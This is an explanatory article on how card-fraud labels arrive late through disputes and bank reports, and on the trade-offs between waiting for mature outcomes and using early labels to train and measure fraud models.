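# Delayed fraud labels and the monitoring of automated decisions

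## How a card payment comes to be labelled as fraud

Card fraud detection is the automated screening of card payments for signs that someone other than the cardholder is paying. The screening has to be fast. Han, Jiang and colleagues report in *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) that software at Ant International, which supports payments for digital wallets, shopping platforms and small merchants, has 250 milliseconds to fetch a customer's payment history, estimate the risk and respond. Finding out whether the decision was right takes weeks or months.

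A label records whether a payment was fraudulent, usually as "fraud" or "genuine"; some writers call it ground truth. The time between a decision and its label is called the label delay, or verification latency in the research literature. Engineers use labels to train the next model, and managers count them to judge how well the present one is working. Delay harms both uses, but managers are less likely to notice its effect, because a fraud that hasn't been labelled yet looks exactly like a genuine payment.

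This problem affects any automated decision whose mistakes surface late, including the actions of AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools). Card payments are a good place to start because the card networks have written limits on how long a dispute may take, and at least one company has published how long its labels actually took to arrive.

### From checkout to the investigator's call

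Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number on 3 March to buy headphones for €240 from a web shop. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the layers of control applied to such a payment, based on the system their industrial partner runs every day.

Basic checks first establish whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase, whether somebody has tried too many times and, where there is a chip to check it against, whether the PIN is right. The cardholder hasn't noticed or reported anything, so the headphone purchase passes. Next come blocking rules, which are if-then statements that the fraud staff write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a made-up example that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the information in the payment request, not the card's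 history, and they have to be quick and raise very few false alarms. The headphone purchase passes these too, and the bank authorizes the payment.

In this design, the software brings in the card's history only at this stage. It uses the average spend, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last purchase to compute a score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraud. The score comes partly from more hand-written rules (the example here gives 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent) and partly from a statistical model trained on labelled payments. If the score is above a threshold, the payment becomes an alert.

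The threshold depends more on capacity than on risk. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define the day's alerts as the *k* highest-scoring payments, where *k* is the number that investigators have time to check. Ant International instead fixes a share of traffic and intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of payments, because each intervention is a nuisance to legitimate customers. Its system can block the payment itself, whereas the statistical model in Dal Pozzolo's account scores payments that the bank has already authorized, so an alert can prevent fraud on the next purchase but not on the one that triggered it.

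Suppose the model gives the headphones purchase a high fraud score. An investigator phones the cardholder, who has never heard of the web shop. The investigator labels the payment "fraudulent", blocks the card, and reviews other recent purchases on it, so one call can produce several labels. These labels can be available on the day of the payment, and they also serve as new training data for the model.

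Investigators can phone only a few cardholders about suspicious payments. If a payment for headphones scores just below the threshold for a call, nobody phones, and the label depends on when the cardholder reads the statement. Some people check weekly and others hardly ever, and the bank's paperwork adds to the delay.

If the cardholder does not dispute a payment within a set number of days, the system labels it genuine by default and adds it to the training data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention one month as an example of the wait. The great majority of "genuine" labels are assigned this way, so the label mostly means that nobody has disputed the payment so far.

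### The dispute and its deadlines

Suppose the cardholder does spot the headphones, on 10 April, and tells the bank. Two records can follow, and people often confuse them. One is a fraud report, in which the cardholder's bank (the issuer) tells the card network that the payment was fraudulent. The other is a dispute, a claim for the money against the shop's bank (the acquirer). When a dispute leads to the payment being returned to the cardholder, this is called a chargeback, and companies often use chargebacks as their label for fraud.

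Visa's April 2024 rules let an issuer dispute a payment made without the physical card only after the issuer has reported the fraud (Visa, 2024). The issuer must file the dispute within 120 calendar days of the date the network processed the payment. Visa last revised that entry in April 2018, so the limit had been the same for at least six years. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, which is undated software documentation, also lists 120 days for every type of fraud dispute, and 75 days for disputes over authorization. For Mastercard, Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a payment processor's guide, gives 120 days from the transaction date for the code "No Cardholder Authorisation", which made up 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024.

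The shop can fight back, and this adds more deadlines. If Visa processed the headphones on 4 March and everyone used all the time available, the case would run like this:

| Step | Visa's general limit | Days since processing | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer opens the dispute | 120 days from processing | 120 | 2 July |
| Acquirer contests it | 30 days from the dispute | 150 | 1 August |
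| Issuer answers | 30 days from the contest | 180 | 31 August |
| Acquirer asks Visa to arbitrate | 10 days from the answer | 190 | 10 September |

A few countries have shorter limits. For domestic payments in Nigeria, the acquirer has two business days to contest a dispute. Few cases will reach the last stage, but the table shows that a fraud label is not final when it first appears. A company that records a dispute as fraud in July may have to change the record in the autumn.

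All these limits apply between banks. National consumer law gives cardholders their right to a refund from the bank and sets its own time limits, so a bank may well accept and report a fraud after the deadline for charging it back has passed.

A fraud can be reported without leading to a chargeback for other reasons. Visa treats a dispute as invalid if the issuer itself confirmed the buyer's identity through the network's online authentication check, even if a thief got past it. An issuer also cannot open a fraud dispute of this kind on an account for which it has opened more than 35 disputes in the previous 120 days. Shops can settle some complaints with pre-dispute tools, which refund the customer before a formal dispute begins.

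Adding the two records together can also inflate a count. In a fact sheet on its programme for monitoring acquirers, Visa (2025) adds fraud reports to disputes and divides the sum by the number of settled payments. The payment processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP* that after a 2026 change the ratio includes payments that banks reported as fraud and both fraud and non-fraud disputes. The headphones would then count twice, once as a report and once as a dispute. The ratio may be suitable for putting pressure on acquirers, but it does not estimate how many payments were fraudulent. Visa also excludes disputes that pre-dispute tools resolved, but this depends on when the data is extracted, so the ratio changes with the extraction date.

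### How quickly the labels arrive

Deadlines set the latest date a label can arrive. To find out when labels usually arrive, one has to follow a cohort (all the decisions from one period) and record how many of its labels have arrived at each age. The cohort's maturity curve shows the share of its eventual fraud labels that has arrived by day 30, day 60 and so on. A cohort is mature when nearly all its labels have arrived.

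Han and colleagues measured how long fraud labels took to arrive for Ant International's payments of April and May 2026, using the labels on record by 26 October. A payment was labelled as fraud if a bank reported it as fraud or a fraud chargeback arrived. Of these labels, 65.5% had arrived by day 30, 85.7% by day 60, 93.9% by day 90 and 98.3% by day 120. It took 95 days for 95% of them to arrive and 135 days for 99%.

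The percentages are shares of the labels reported by 26 October. If more labels came in afterwards, the true curve must lie a little lower, but it is hard to say by how much. Payments from the start of April were observed for 208 days, and those from the end of May for only 148. The May cohort seems to mature faster, with 99% of its labels in by day 124, compared with day 148 for April. Some of that difference could come from the shorter observation period, since a label that would have arrived on day 170 could not be counted for a payment made in late May.

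Han and colleagues also give figures for chargebacks alone, 99% of which had arrived by day 119, just inside the 120 days that the card networks allow. The combined labels took until day 135 to reach 99%, so the last to arrive are probably bank reports with no chargeback behind them. By day 30, 64.1% of the chargebacks had arrived, against 65.5% of the combined labels. Bank reports therefore gave little extra early warning at Ant International, even though Visa's rules put them before the dispute. These figures cover only two months at one firm, and a company with other banks and customers could see a larger gain.

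This affects how fraud appears on a chart. In a simple example, fraud is steady, each day's payments eventually produce 1,000 fraud labels, and a dashboard plots the labels received so far against the payment date.

| Age of the cohort | Fraud labels on the dashboard | Apparent change from 1,000 | Chargebacks only, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 983 | −2% | 994 |
| 90 days | 939 | −6% | 944 |
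| 60 days | 857 | −14% | 853 |
| 30 days | 655 | −34% | 641 |

The line slopes down towards the present only because newer payments have had less time to be labelled as fraud. Cohorts younger than 30 days will show even lower rates. Someone who reads the line as a record of fraud would conclude that fraud has fallen by a third in recent months, and might credit the new model or suggest raising the threshold slightly to inconvenience fewer customers.

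Comparing cohorts at the same age removes most of the distortion from delayed labels, but not all of it. At day 30, the April cohort had 67.2% of its eventual fraud labels and the May cohort had 64.1%. If the two months had identical fraud, May would therefore have shown nearly 5% fewer labels at that age, solely because reporting was slower.

Label delay distorts a comparison between two models running side by side much less than it distorts either model's measured fraud rate. Ant International tested a new model against an older one on payments to small merchants. The payments in the final stage had between 11 and 83 days of follow-up, far less than labels need to mature. The new model's chargeback rate by amount was 28% lower, with a 95% interval from 11% to 42%. Both models had handled randomly assigned payments from the same dates, so their chargeback counts were incomplete in about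 the same proportion, and the relative difference can still be valid even though neither rate is final. This assumes that the frauds the two models miss come to light equally fast. If the new model mainly let through the kinds that cardholders are slow to notice, it would look better at this stage than it is.

The curve also shows that, with Ant International's delays, a company that labels every undisputed payment genuine by default after 30 days would mislabel about a third of the payments that eventually get a fraud label. It would train on those wrong labels unless it went back and corrected them.

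### Late, missing and wrong labels

So far the trouble has been lateness, which time cures. Two other defects stay in the data however long one waits.

Some payments never receive a label, and the largest source of these gaps may be the fraud system itself, because a declined payment never shows whether it would have been fraudulent. Visa forbids issuers to open a fraud dispute unless the cardholder has lost money, and a cardholder loses nothing on a payment that did not go through. If the software had declined the headphones, nobody could later tell from the chargebacks whether it had stopped a thief or turned away a genuine customer. These missing labels become a statistical problem when companies estimate error rates. In its test, Ant International had the competing models score the small merchants' payments for eight weeks without intervening, so that it could learn the outcomes of the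 payments each model would have stopped. This meant letting some fraud go through during the test.

Other frauds are never labelled because the cardholder doesn't notice them. A €4 charge from a plausible-sounding shop may never be questioned. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that the unlabelled payments include frauds that the system missed and the cardholder ignored, and the default rule then labels these as genuine. Even fraud that a bank knows about may not be reported to the network. In Latin America and the Caribbean, Visa allows issuers to leave up to 5% of all fraud unreported and requires them to classify at least 90% of the reported fraud correctly.

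Some labels arrive but are wrong, typically because a customer disputes a purchase they really made. Often this is an honest mistake. Visa's *Other Fraud*, a help page for merchants, lists an unclear or confusing merchant name among the common causes of such disputes. For example, a charge for headphones might appear on the statement under the name of a holding company the buyer has never heard of. Sometimes the customer wants to keep the goods and get the money back. The industry calls this first-party fraud, or friendly fraud, and Visa's rules require an issuer to review any cardholder who raises five or more fraud disputes within 12 months. The shop loses money, but no card was stolen. The payment came from the cardholder's own device and the goods went to the cardholder's own address, so a model trained on the label to recognize stolen cards learns to treat that pattern as suspicious.

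It is difficult to establish how common wrong labels are. Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, but that total covers all types of dispute and does not separate honest claims from false ones. Since an April 2026 update, shops have been able to use one of Visa's pre-dispute tools to share evidence about suspicious claims with banks, which Visa expects to reduce friendly fraud.

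Visa lets a shop contest a fraud claim by pointing to two earlier payments with the same card. The issuer must never have reported either payment as fraud, and both must be more than 120 days old (and as a rule no more than a year). Both must also match the disputed payment in device or internet address and in at least one further detail, such as the customer's login or delivery address. Like the people who train fraud models, Visa assumes that a payment was genuine if it has drawn no complaint for long enough, though Visa waits about four months and a modeller may wait only one.

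A company also mislabels payments if it counts every chargeback as fraud. Customers also dispute payments for goods that never arrived, and Visa's time limit for those disputes may start on the expected delivery date and extend up to 540 days after the payment. Including these disputes lengthens the label delay and trains the model to detect unreliable shops as well as fraud.

### Two kinds of drift

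The steady rate of 1,000 frauds a day was a simplification. In practice, customers change their habits and criminals change their methods, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that label delay is harmful when this happens. If payments never changed, labels from last winter would be as good as labels from last week. The researchers use "concept drift" for changes by both customers and fraudsters. The term can cover two things that are useful to separate.

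Input drift is a change in the mix of cases the model receives. For example, suppose 90% of a web shop's payments are domestic, with a fraud rate of 0.1%, and 10% come from abroad, with a rate of 1%. The overall fraud rate is 0.19%. If the shop starts advertising in other countries and the foreign share doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.28%, although neither type of payment has become riskier.

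Concept drift is a change in how likely fraud is among cases that look the same. Suppose the original shop's mix stays at 90 to 10, but a gang buys a batch of stolen domestic card numbers and the fraud rate among domestic payments doubles to 0.2%. The overall rate again comes to 0.28%, but this time the payments look just as they did before.

Counting billing addresses reveals the input drift on the day it starts, without any labels, but the gang's fraud becomes visible only as labels arrive. With delays like Ant International's, a cohort from the first day of the attack would show a fraud rate of about 0.18% on day 30, compared with 0.19% for the mature cohorts from before the attack. The chart would show a slight fall even though fraud had risen by almost half. An analyst who compared the 0.18% with the 0.12% that older cohorts showed at the same age would see the attack clearly, thirty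 days after it began.

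## The case for waiting until outcomes are complete

Comparing cohorts at the same age reveals the gang's attack after thirty days, but not how much fraud the gang committed or what share of it the model let through. About a third of the labels needed to measure these have yet to arrive. A cautious company would wait for them. It would quote error rates only for mature cohorts, and train its next model only on payments old enough that the lack of a dispute is good evidence the payment was legitimate.

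Besides having incomplete counts, young cohorts make a model look better than it is, because the frauds it catches are labelled before the ones it misses. Suppose a month contains 1,000 frauds, and the model catches 400 and misses 600. Investigators confirm the 400 by phone within a day or so, but the company learns of the 600 only through disputes and bank reports. If those arrive as fast as Ant International's labels did, the company knows of 393 of the missed frauds by day 30. It then calculates that the model missed 393 frauds out of 793, or 50%, when the true figure is 60%. The estimate rises to 56% by day 60 and just under 60% by day 120, although the model hasn't changed.

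Training on recent payments causes a different problem, because frauds that haven't been reported yet enter the training data labeled as genuine. These errors may affect only a tenth or so of the frauds in a year of training data, but they are concentrated in the newest payments. A fraud scheme that began three weeks ago has no older examples for the model to learn from, and many of its recent ones are labeled genuine. A company that includes fresh data to catch new fraud can therefore end up training its model to give that fraud low scores.

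### Leaving a gap

In practice, waiting means leaving a gap between the payments that engineers use to train a model and the ones they use to test it. With example dates, the procedure runs like this:

1. Pick a maturity age from the maturity curve. A stricter standard takes longer to meet, and at Ant International going from 95% of the fraud labels to 99% took another forty days. Say the company picks 120 days.
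2. On the day of training, leave out every payment younger than that. A model trained on 31 May learns from payments made up to 31 January.
3. Test the model on June's payments rather than February's, because June is when it would start work.
4. Let the test payments mature as well. The last of June's payments turns 120 days old on 28 October, and only then does the company calculate the error rate.
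5. Retrain on a fixed schedule, moving the training window forward each time, and compare successive models on cohorts of the same age.

Researchers who work from an archive will overstate a model's performance if they skip the gap between the training and test periods. Nearly every label in a two-year-old archive is complete, so they can train on payments up to 31 May and test on those from 1 June. The training data then shows which of May's undisputed payments were frauds, which nobody could have known on 31 May.

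In *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (1999), Chan, Fan and colleagues used 500,000 Chase Bank records spanning one year. They trained on payments from October 1995 to May 1996, validated on June and tested on September. They left out July and August because of the billing cycle. The bank took a month to bill the customer, who then had another month to pay, so nobody could determine a payment's true label in less than two months. They argued that it made no sense to build a model from one month's payments and use it to screen the next month's.

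In a second experiment, on a learning method that gives more weight to expensive mistakes, the same team trained on one month's data and tested on data from two months later, which gave ten such pairs from twelve months of data. If January is for training and March for testing, a payment from 31 January is only a month old when the test begins, half the time that the researchers' own reasoning requires. At Ant International, even a 60-day wait would have missed about 14% of fraud labels.

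To compare cohorts at equal age, the company also has to store the date on which each label arrived. If it stores only the current label of each payment, it can't reconstruct what it knew in February about January's payments. With the dates, it can lay out its cohorts as in the table below. The example has 1,000 frauds a month from January to March and 1,200 in April, and the labels arrive at Ant International's pace.

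| Month of payment | Fraud labels by day 30 | By day 60 | By day 90 | By day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 655 | 857 | 939 | 983 |
| February | 655 | 857 | 939 | not yet known |
| March | 655 | 857 | not yet known | not yet known |
| April | 786 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

The newest figure in each row falls from January to April, like the line on the dashboard, but the day-30 column shows the true rise of 20%. A strict advocate of waiting would treat the day-30 column only as a warning, because the speed of reporting can change from month to month, as it did for Ant International between April and May. The company needs the day-120 figure to find out how much fraud April had, and it won't have that figure until late August.

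### What old training data costs

A company that waits always uses a model whose newest training data is at least one label delay old. With a maturity age of 120 days and monthly retraining, the newest payment in the training data is between 120 and about 150 days old while the model is in use. How much this matters depends on how much fresher labels would have improved the model.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning in Delayed Label* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) examined this question with real data on bank transfers. A bank wanted to predict whether a newly added account number would be used for fraudulent transfers within the next 30 days. The data covered about 6.5 million such accounts from September 2021 to August 2022, and fewer than one in a thousand were fraudulent. The bank identified most of the fraudulent accounts within a few days. After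 30 days, it labelled any account it had not identified as fraudulent as genuine.

The researchers compared two ways of keeping a model current. A continuous learner updates with each label as it arrives, so a fraud from September can improve the model in September. A batch learner waits until the labels are complete. The bank had complete labels for September's accounts at the end of October, so a retrained model could go into use in early November. The researchers used the first three months of data for tuning and initial training, and the test ran from January to August 2022. The gap between the two periods, December, was as long as the label delay.

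The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. It is higher when the model ranks more of the frauds near the top, and a random ranking would score about 0.1%. Adaptive Random Forest, the best continuous learner, and XGBoost, the best batch learner, both combine many decision trees.

| Model | Training | Average score, January to August |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | Updated with each label on arrival | 14.23 |
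| XGBoost | Trained once, never updated | 19.92 |
| XGBoost | Retrained monthly on one month of data | 19.15 |
| XGBoost | Retrained monthly on three months of data | 23.41 |

The method that waited for complete labels performed better in all eight months. But it also used a different learning method, XGBoost, which might have performed better on any schedule. The study's simplest models, single decision trees, allow a closer comparison, and their results are mixed. A tree that updated with every label scored 8.80, which is better than the 7.96 of a tree rebuilt each month on one month of data but worse than the 11.87 of a tree rebuilt each month on three months of data.

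The number of fraud examples seems to have mattered more than how recent they were. A month of data held about 540,000 accounts and therefore at most about 540 frauds, and XGBoost retrained on so few did slightly worse than XGBoost that was never retrained. The rarity of fraud also seems to have hurt a continuous tree with an automatic drift detector, which scored only 1.95. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that such detectors react mainly to errors on genuine cases, because genuine cases are so numerous, and may discard the branches that recognize fraud.

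The most useful comparison for deciding how long to wait is between the frozen XGBoost model and the one retrained on three months of data. They use the same method and about the same amount of data, so the main difference is the data's age. From February to May, the frozen model's newest examples were one to four months older than the retrained model's, and its average score was 10% lower. From June to August, they were five to seven months older, and its score was 26% lower. Waiting 120 days instead of 30 would make a bank's newest examples three months older, which might lower this score by about a tenth. Seven monthly scores from one bank can't support a more precise estimate, and in March the frozen model scored higher, perhaps because an old fraud scheme had come back.

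Amekoe and colleagues also used artificial data, which let them set the delay. They generated five streams of a million records each, and in four of them the rule for separating the two classes changed after every 250,000 records. The average label delay was as long as 70,000 records. Longer delays slowed recovery after a change for both continuous and batch learners, but delay had almost no effect in the streams where the old and new rules were similar.

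### Opponents who adapt

Malware detection is a harsher test, because attackers keep changing their software to escape detection. *Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024) simulated an antivirus company that receives Android apps in the order in which they first appeared. It split the apps into 250 periods of 500 and retrained the detector whenever its errors suggested that the malware had changed. It measured harm as total "exposure", which counts each malicious app once for every period in which it goes undetected.

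With immediate labels, retraining cut exposure to about half that of a frozen detector. Each additional ten periods of label delay raised exposure by about 50,000 points, which the researchers put at 6.66%. At a delay of 81 periods, a third of the stream, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels. Beyond that delay, the retrained detector did no better than the frozen one. With a second method that was quicker to flag changes, retraining stopped helping at a delay of 61 periods.

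Botacin and Gomes then looked at where the delay comes from. An antivirus company gets its reliable labels by running suspicious apps in an isolated environment or handing them to human analysts, and it can't process everything at once. If the queue could handle only half of each period's apps, the effect was about the same as a delay of 51 periods. In the worst arrangements, exposure was about 75% higher than with unlimited capacity. At 70% capacity, provisional labels from a second classifier removed nearly all of the effective delay, which was otherwise 31 periods, but at 60% they made no difference.

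These periods have no fixed length in days, so the study's results can't be converted into a number of weeks that a fraud team can safely wait. The exposure measure also gives delay a lot of weight, since an undetected app adds to the total in every period, whereas a fraudulent payment happens once. An undetected app does still resemble a fraud scheme that keeps producing new payments until somebody stops it. A more practical difference is that an antivirus company can buy more analysis capacity, but a bank can't make its customers read their statements sooner.

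Whether a wait is too long therefore depends on how quickly fraud changes. Suppose a scheme lasts 200 days and the company waits 120 days and retrains monthly. The model will first be trained on examples of the scheme between day 120 and day 150, so it can help for the last 50 to 80 days. If the scheme lasts only 90 days, it will be over before the model is trained on any examples of it. The thief, meanwhile, finds out within seconds whether a payment went through and can try something else the same afternoon.

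Waiting for complete outcomes does little harm when fraud changes slowly or old schemes keep returning. It also does less harm when fraud is so rare that collecting a useful training set takes several months anyway. It does a lot of harm when criminals change their methods faster than labels mature, and a company may not know which situation it is in until the labels arrive.

Once investigators recognize a new attack, staff can write a rule to block it without retraining the model. But someone who favours waiting can't consistently rely on such rules, because they are based on early labels from an immature cohort, which the company would ignore under the strict position. On real card data, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) substantially improved the precision of alerts by training one model on investigators' quick labels and another on the delayed ones. The argument for waiting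 is therefore much stronger for measuring a model than for training it. A company can train a model on early labels and wait until the cohort is mature to report its error rate.

### What bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors used to take much the same position on measurement. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), widely known as SR 11-7, about the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. They wanted banks to carry out "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. One form of this, back-testing, makes the comparison over a period that was not used to build the model and that matches the model's "forecast horizon or performance window". For a model that predicts whether anyone will report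 a payment as fraud within 120 days, the window is 120 days.

The full text, which the OCC (2011) published as an attachment to its own bulletin, also covers models whose outcomes take a long time to arrive. The agencies still expected banks to back-test these models over that long period. In the meantime, banks were to use "early warning" metrics, starting very shortly after a model's introduction, but these were "not substitutes for back-testing". In the earlier table, the day-30 column would be an early warning and the day-120 column the back-test. When a bank adjusted a model, the agencies also wanted it to test the old and new versions side by side against realized outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one.

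On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which they issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, rescinded the OCC's 2011 version of the guidance.

The agencies kept outcomes analysis and still list back-testing as one method, but they now leave the approach to each bank, depending on what the model is for, how it works and what data is available. They dropped the passage on long forecast horizons and early-warning metrics, which contained the only direct advice on what to do while outcomes are still arriving. They also dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year.

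The new guidance also has less force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still take action if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The agencies' definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, including fraud scores. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a BankThink opinion piece in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, also counts fraud detection among the uses that major banks govern under this framework. Hand-written blocking rules probably fall outside the definition, because the agencies exclude rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI and AI agents.

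In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence. The framework's uses include fraud detection and payments, but the OCC designed it mainly for generative systems and agents. According to a footnote, the April principles apply to other models. The framework also does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The April guidance is therefore the relevant guidance for a conventional fraud model in December 2026, and it lets each bank decide how long to wait before treating an undisputed payment as genuine.

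## The case for using early and partial labels

An investigator phoned the cardholder about the headphones, so the company had a fraud label on the day of the payment. Under a strict 120-day wait, its engineers would not use that label until July. They would also wait to use the labels that arrive in the first month, which at Ant International made up about two thirds of the total. The argument for using early labels is that engineers can work out how they differ from mature ones and allow for the difference, and that using them this way does less harm than training a model on fraud that is four months old.

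### Separate models for calls and disputes

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues divide a company's labels into feedback and delayed samples. Feedback consists of the quick labels from investigators' calls. The delayed samples are all the payments from an earlier day, which get their labels from disputes or by default. For simplicity, the researchers assume that these labels take the same number of days to arrive for every payment. With a delay of seven days, the company would know on 10 March which of the 3 March payments were fraudulent, but would have only feedback for later payments.

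In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues argued against training one model on all these labels together. Feedback is current, while delayed samples may be out of date by the time they arrive. Feedback also contains a much higher share of fraud. If half of the alerts are correct, half of the feedback samples are frauds, compared with about one in 500 of the delayed samples. And because the previous day's model chose which payments to check, a model trained on feedback learns to judge suspicious payments and may do badly on ordinary ones. In a pooled training set, the delayed samples would outweigh the few feedback labels.

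The researchers therefore train one model on each set and average the two fraud probabilities. If the feedback model scores a payment at 0.98 and the other scores it at 0.90, the average is 0.94. Investigators can check so few payments that only averages very close to 1 lead to a call. In practice, a payment therefore needs a high score from both models. The researchers also tried changing the weights daily, but even choosing each day's best weight in hindsight hardly improved the results. The best weight averaged 0.52.

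They tested the method on 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, from two periods between September 2013 and May 2015. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, and the label delay was seven days. The archive contained every label, but each model received only the labels that its own alerts would have produced and those for payments at least seven days old. The table gives the results for the larger dataset, which has 54.8 million payments. The last column is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment.

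| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed samples, two models averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for all of the past week's payments | 30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed samples, pooled | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed samples only | 25 | 0.94 |

No company could build the model in the third row, because none has correct labels for all of last week's payments. That model ranked payments best overall, but the averaged models found seven more fraudulent cards a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a model must be trained on very suspicious payments to tell which of them are frauds, and most of a week's payments are ordinary. The five models ranked in the same order by fraudulent cards found on the smaller dataset.

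The researchers then repeated the test with a delay of 15 days and twice as many days of feedback. The averaged models found 38 fraudulent cards a day, the model trained only on delayed samples found 24, and a model they never updated found 23. Retraining on labels two weeks old therefore added one card a day, compared with four in the smaller dataset.

One experiment simulated sudden changes in fraud by joining payments from two non-consecutive months, in ten different combinations. After the join, the share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 12.5% for the model trained only on delayed samples and by 7.7% for the averaged models.

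Real disputes take months rather than 7 or 15 days, so a company's delayed samples would be older than the ones in these tests, and feedback might help it even more. But the tests used the archive's labels as the investigators' answers, so the investigators never made a mistake.

### How suspicious an unreported payment is

Feedback covers a tiny share of payments. For the rest, the company has to decide how to interpret the lack of a complaint so far. Online advertisers have the same problem, because someone who clicks on an ad may buy the product up to a month later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay. The lack of a sale becomes good evidence that there won't be one only after the predicted delay has passed.

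The same reasoning works for fraud. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Suppose the delay before a fraud is reported is exponential, so an unreported fraud is equally likely to be reported tomorrow however old it is. If each unreported fraud is reported at rate *r* per day, the average delay is 1/*r* days, and the share of frauds still unreported after *e* days is exp(−*re*).

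A payment can be unreported after *e* days because it is genuine, which has probability 1 − *p*, or because it is a fraud that nobody has reported yet, which has probability *p*·exp(−*re*). The chance that an unreported payment is a fraud is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

*p*·exp(−*re*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−*re*))

With *p* = 2%, an average delay of 30 days and a payment 30 days old, exp(−*re*) is 0.368. The top of the fraction is 0.00736 and the bottom is 0.98736, which gives about 0.75%. Other ages give the following results:

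| Age of the payment | Frauds still unreported | Chance that an unreported payment is a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | 2.00% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.75% |
| 60 days | 14% | 0.28% |
| 120 days | 2% | 0.04% |

A company that calls every undisputed payment genuine after 30 days treats the 0.75% chance of fraud as zero. The error on each payment is small, but among a million such payments the company would label about 7,400 frauds as genuine. A company that discards all recent payments makes the opposite mistake of ignoring the evidence that a month without a complaint provides. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) makes the general point that the time a case has gone without a label is informative, although people usually treat delay as only a loss of data.

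*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) shows how to train Chapelle's two models together. Both *p* and *r* depend on the details of the case. A case reported after *d* days contributes *p*·*r*·exp(−*rd*) to the calculation, and a case without a report contributes the denominator of the fraction above. Training finds the models that make the whole record most probable, so nobody has to pick a day after which an undisputed payment counts as genuine.

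The method relies on assumptions that suit advertising better than fraud. Safari and colleagues list several, including that the true probability stays fixed over time and that a sale can't be undone. But a company wants early labels because it fears that the probability of fraud has changed, and a fraud dispute can fail months after it starts.

The exponential shape is less of a problem. An exponential curve fitted to Ant International's labels at day 30 predicts that 88% will have arrived by day 60 and 96% by day 90. The measured figures were 86% and 94%, so the real delays were slightly longer than predicted.

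Some advertising systems avoid modelling the delay. According to *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, engineers either wait a long time to see whether each click leads to a sale, or immediately record every click as a failure and add a second, positive copy if a sale follows. The second option keeps the data fresh, but the model learns from wrong labels until the positive copies arrive.

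### Scaling up a young cohort

A manager usually wants to know how many frauds a cohort contains, not the probability that each payment is fraudulent. Suppose a cohort of 10,000 payments has 131 fraud reports by day 30. If 65.5% of fraud labels normally arrive by then, the cohort should end up with 131 / 0.655 = 200 frauds, or 2% of payments. Safari and colleagues' own estimator is a more general version of this division. They fit an ordinary model that counts every unreported case as negative, then correct it for the share of outcomes that should have arrived by each case's age.

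Insurers have to make the same kind of correction. Flonner (2026) explains in *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims* that an insurer valuing its claims on a given date knows only about those already reported, so it has to allow for the rest. The paper's model includes reporting delays, but Flonner could not check that part on real medical records, because they show when treatment took place and not when the claim reached the insurer.

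Some of the uncertainty in the estimate of 200 frauds comes from chance. If each fraud independently has a 65.5% chance of being reported by day 30, the true total probably lies between 180 and 220. A change in reporting speed can cause a larger error. If customers or banks now report more slowly and only 50% of the labels have arrived, the same 131 reports imply 262 frauds. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that scaling up works only if the maturity curve is stable and the early labels are representative of the later ones.

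The count at day 30 could come from 200 frauds with normal reporting or 262 with slow reporting. The next month's labels help distinguish the two, because with 200 frauds and normal reporting, about 40 more should arrive by day 60. If 70 arrive, the company learns a month late that its estimate was too low.

Estimating the maturity curve from recent payments introduces another error, because the delays observed so far are too short on average. Thirty days after a payment, the company can only have seen delays of 30 days or less. If the true average is 30 days and the delays are exponential, the observed delays will average 12.5 days. An analyst who took 12.5 days as the true average would conclude that 91% of the labels had arrived, when the real share was 63%. A cohort with 1,000 frauds would have 632 reports by then, and the analyst would estimate a total of only about 695 frauds.

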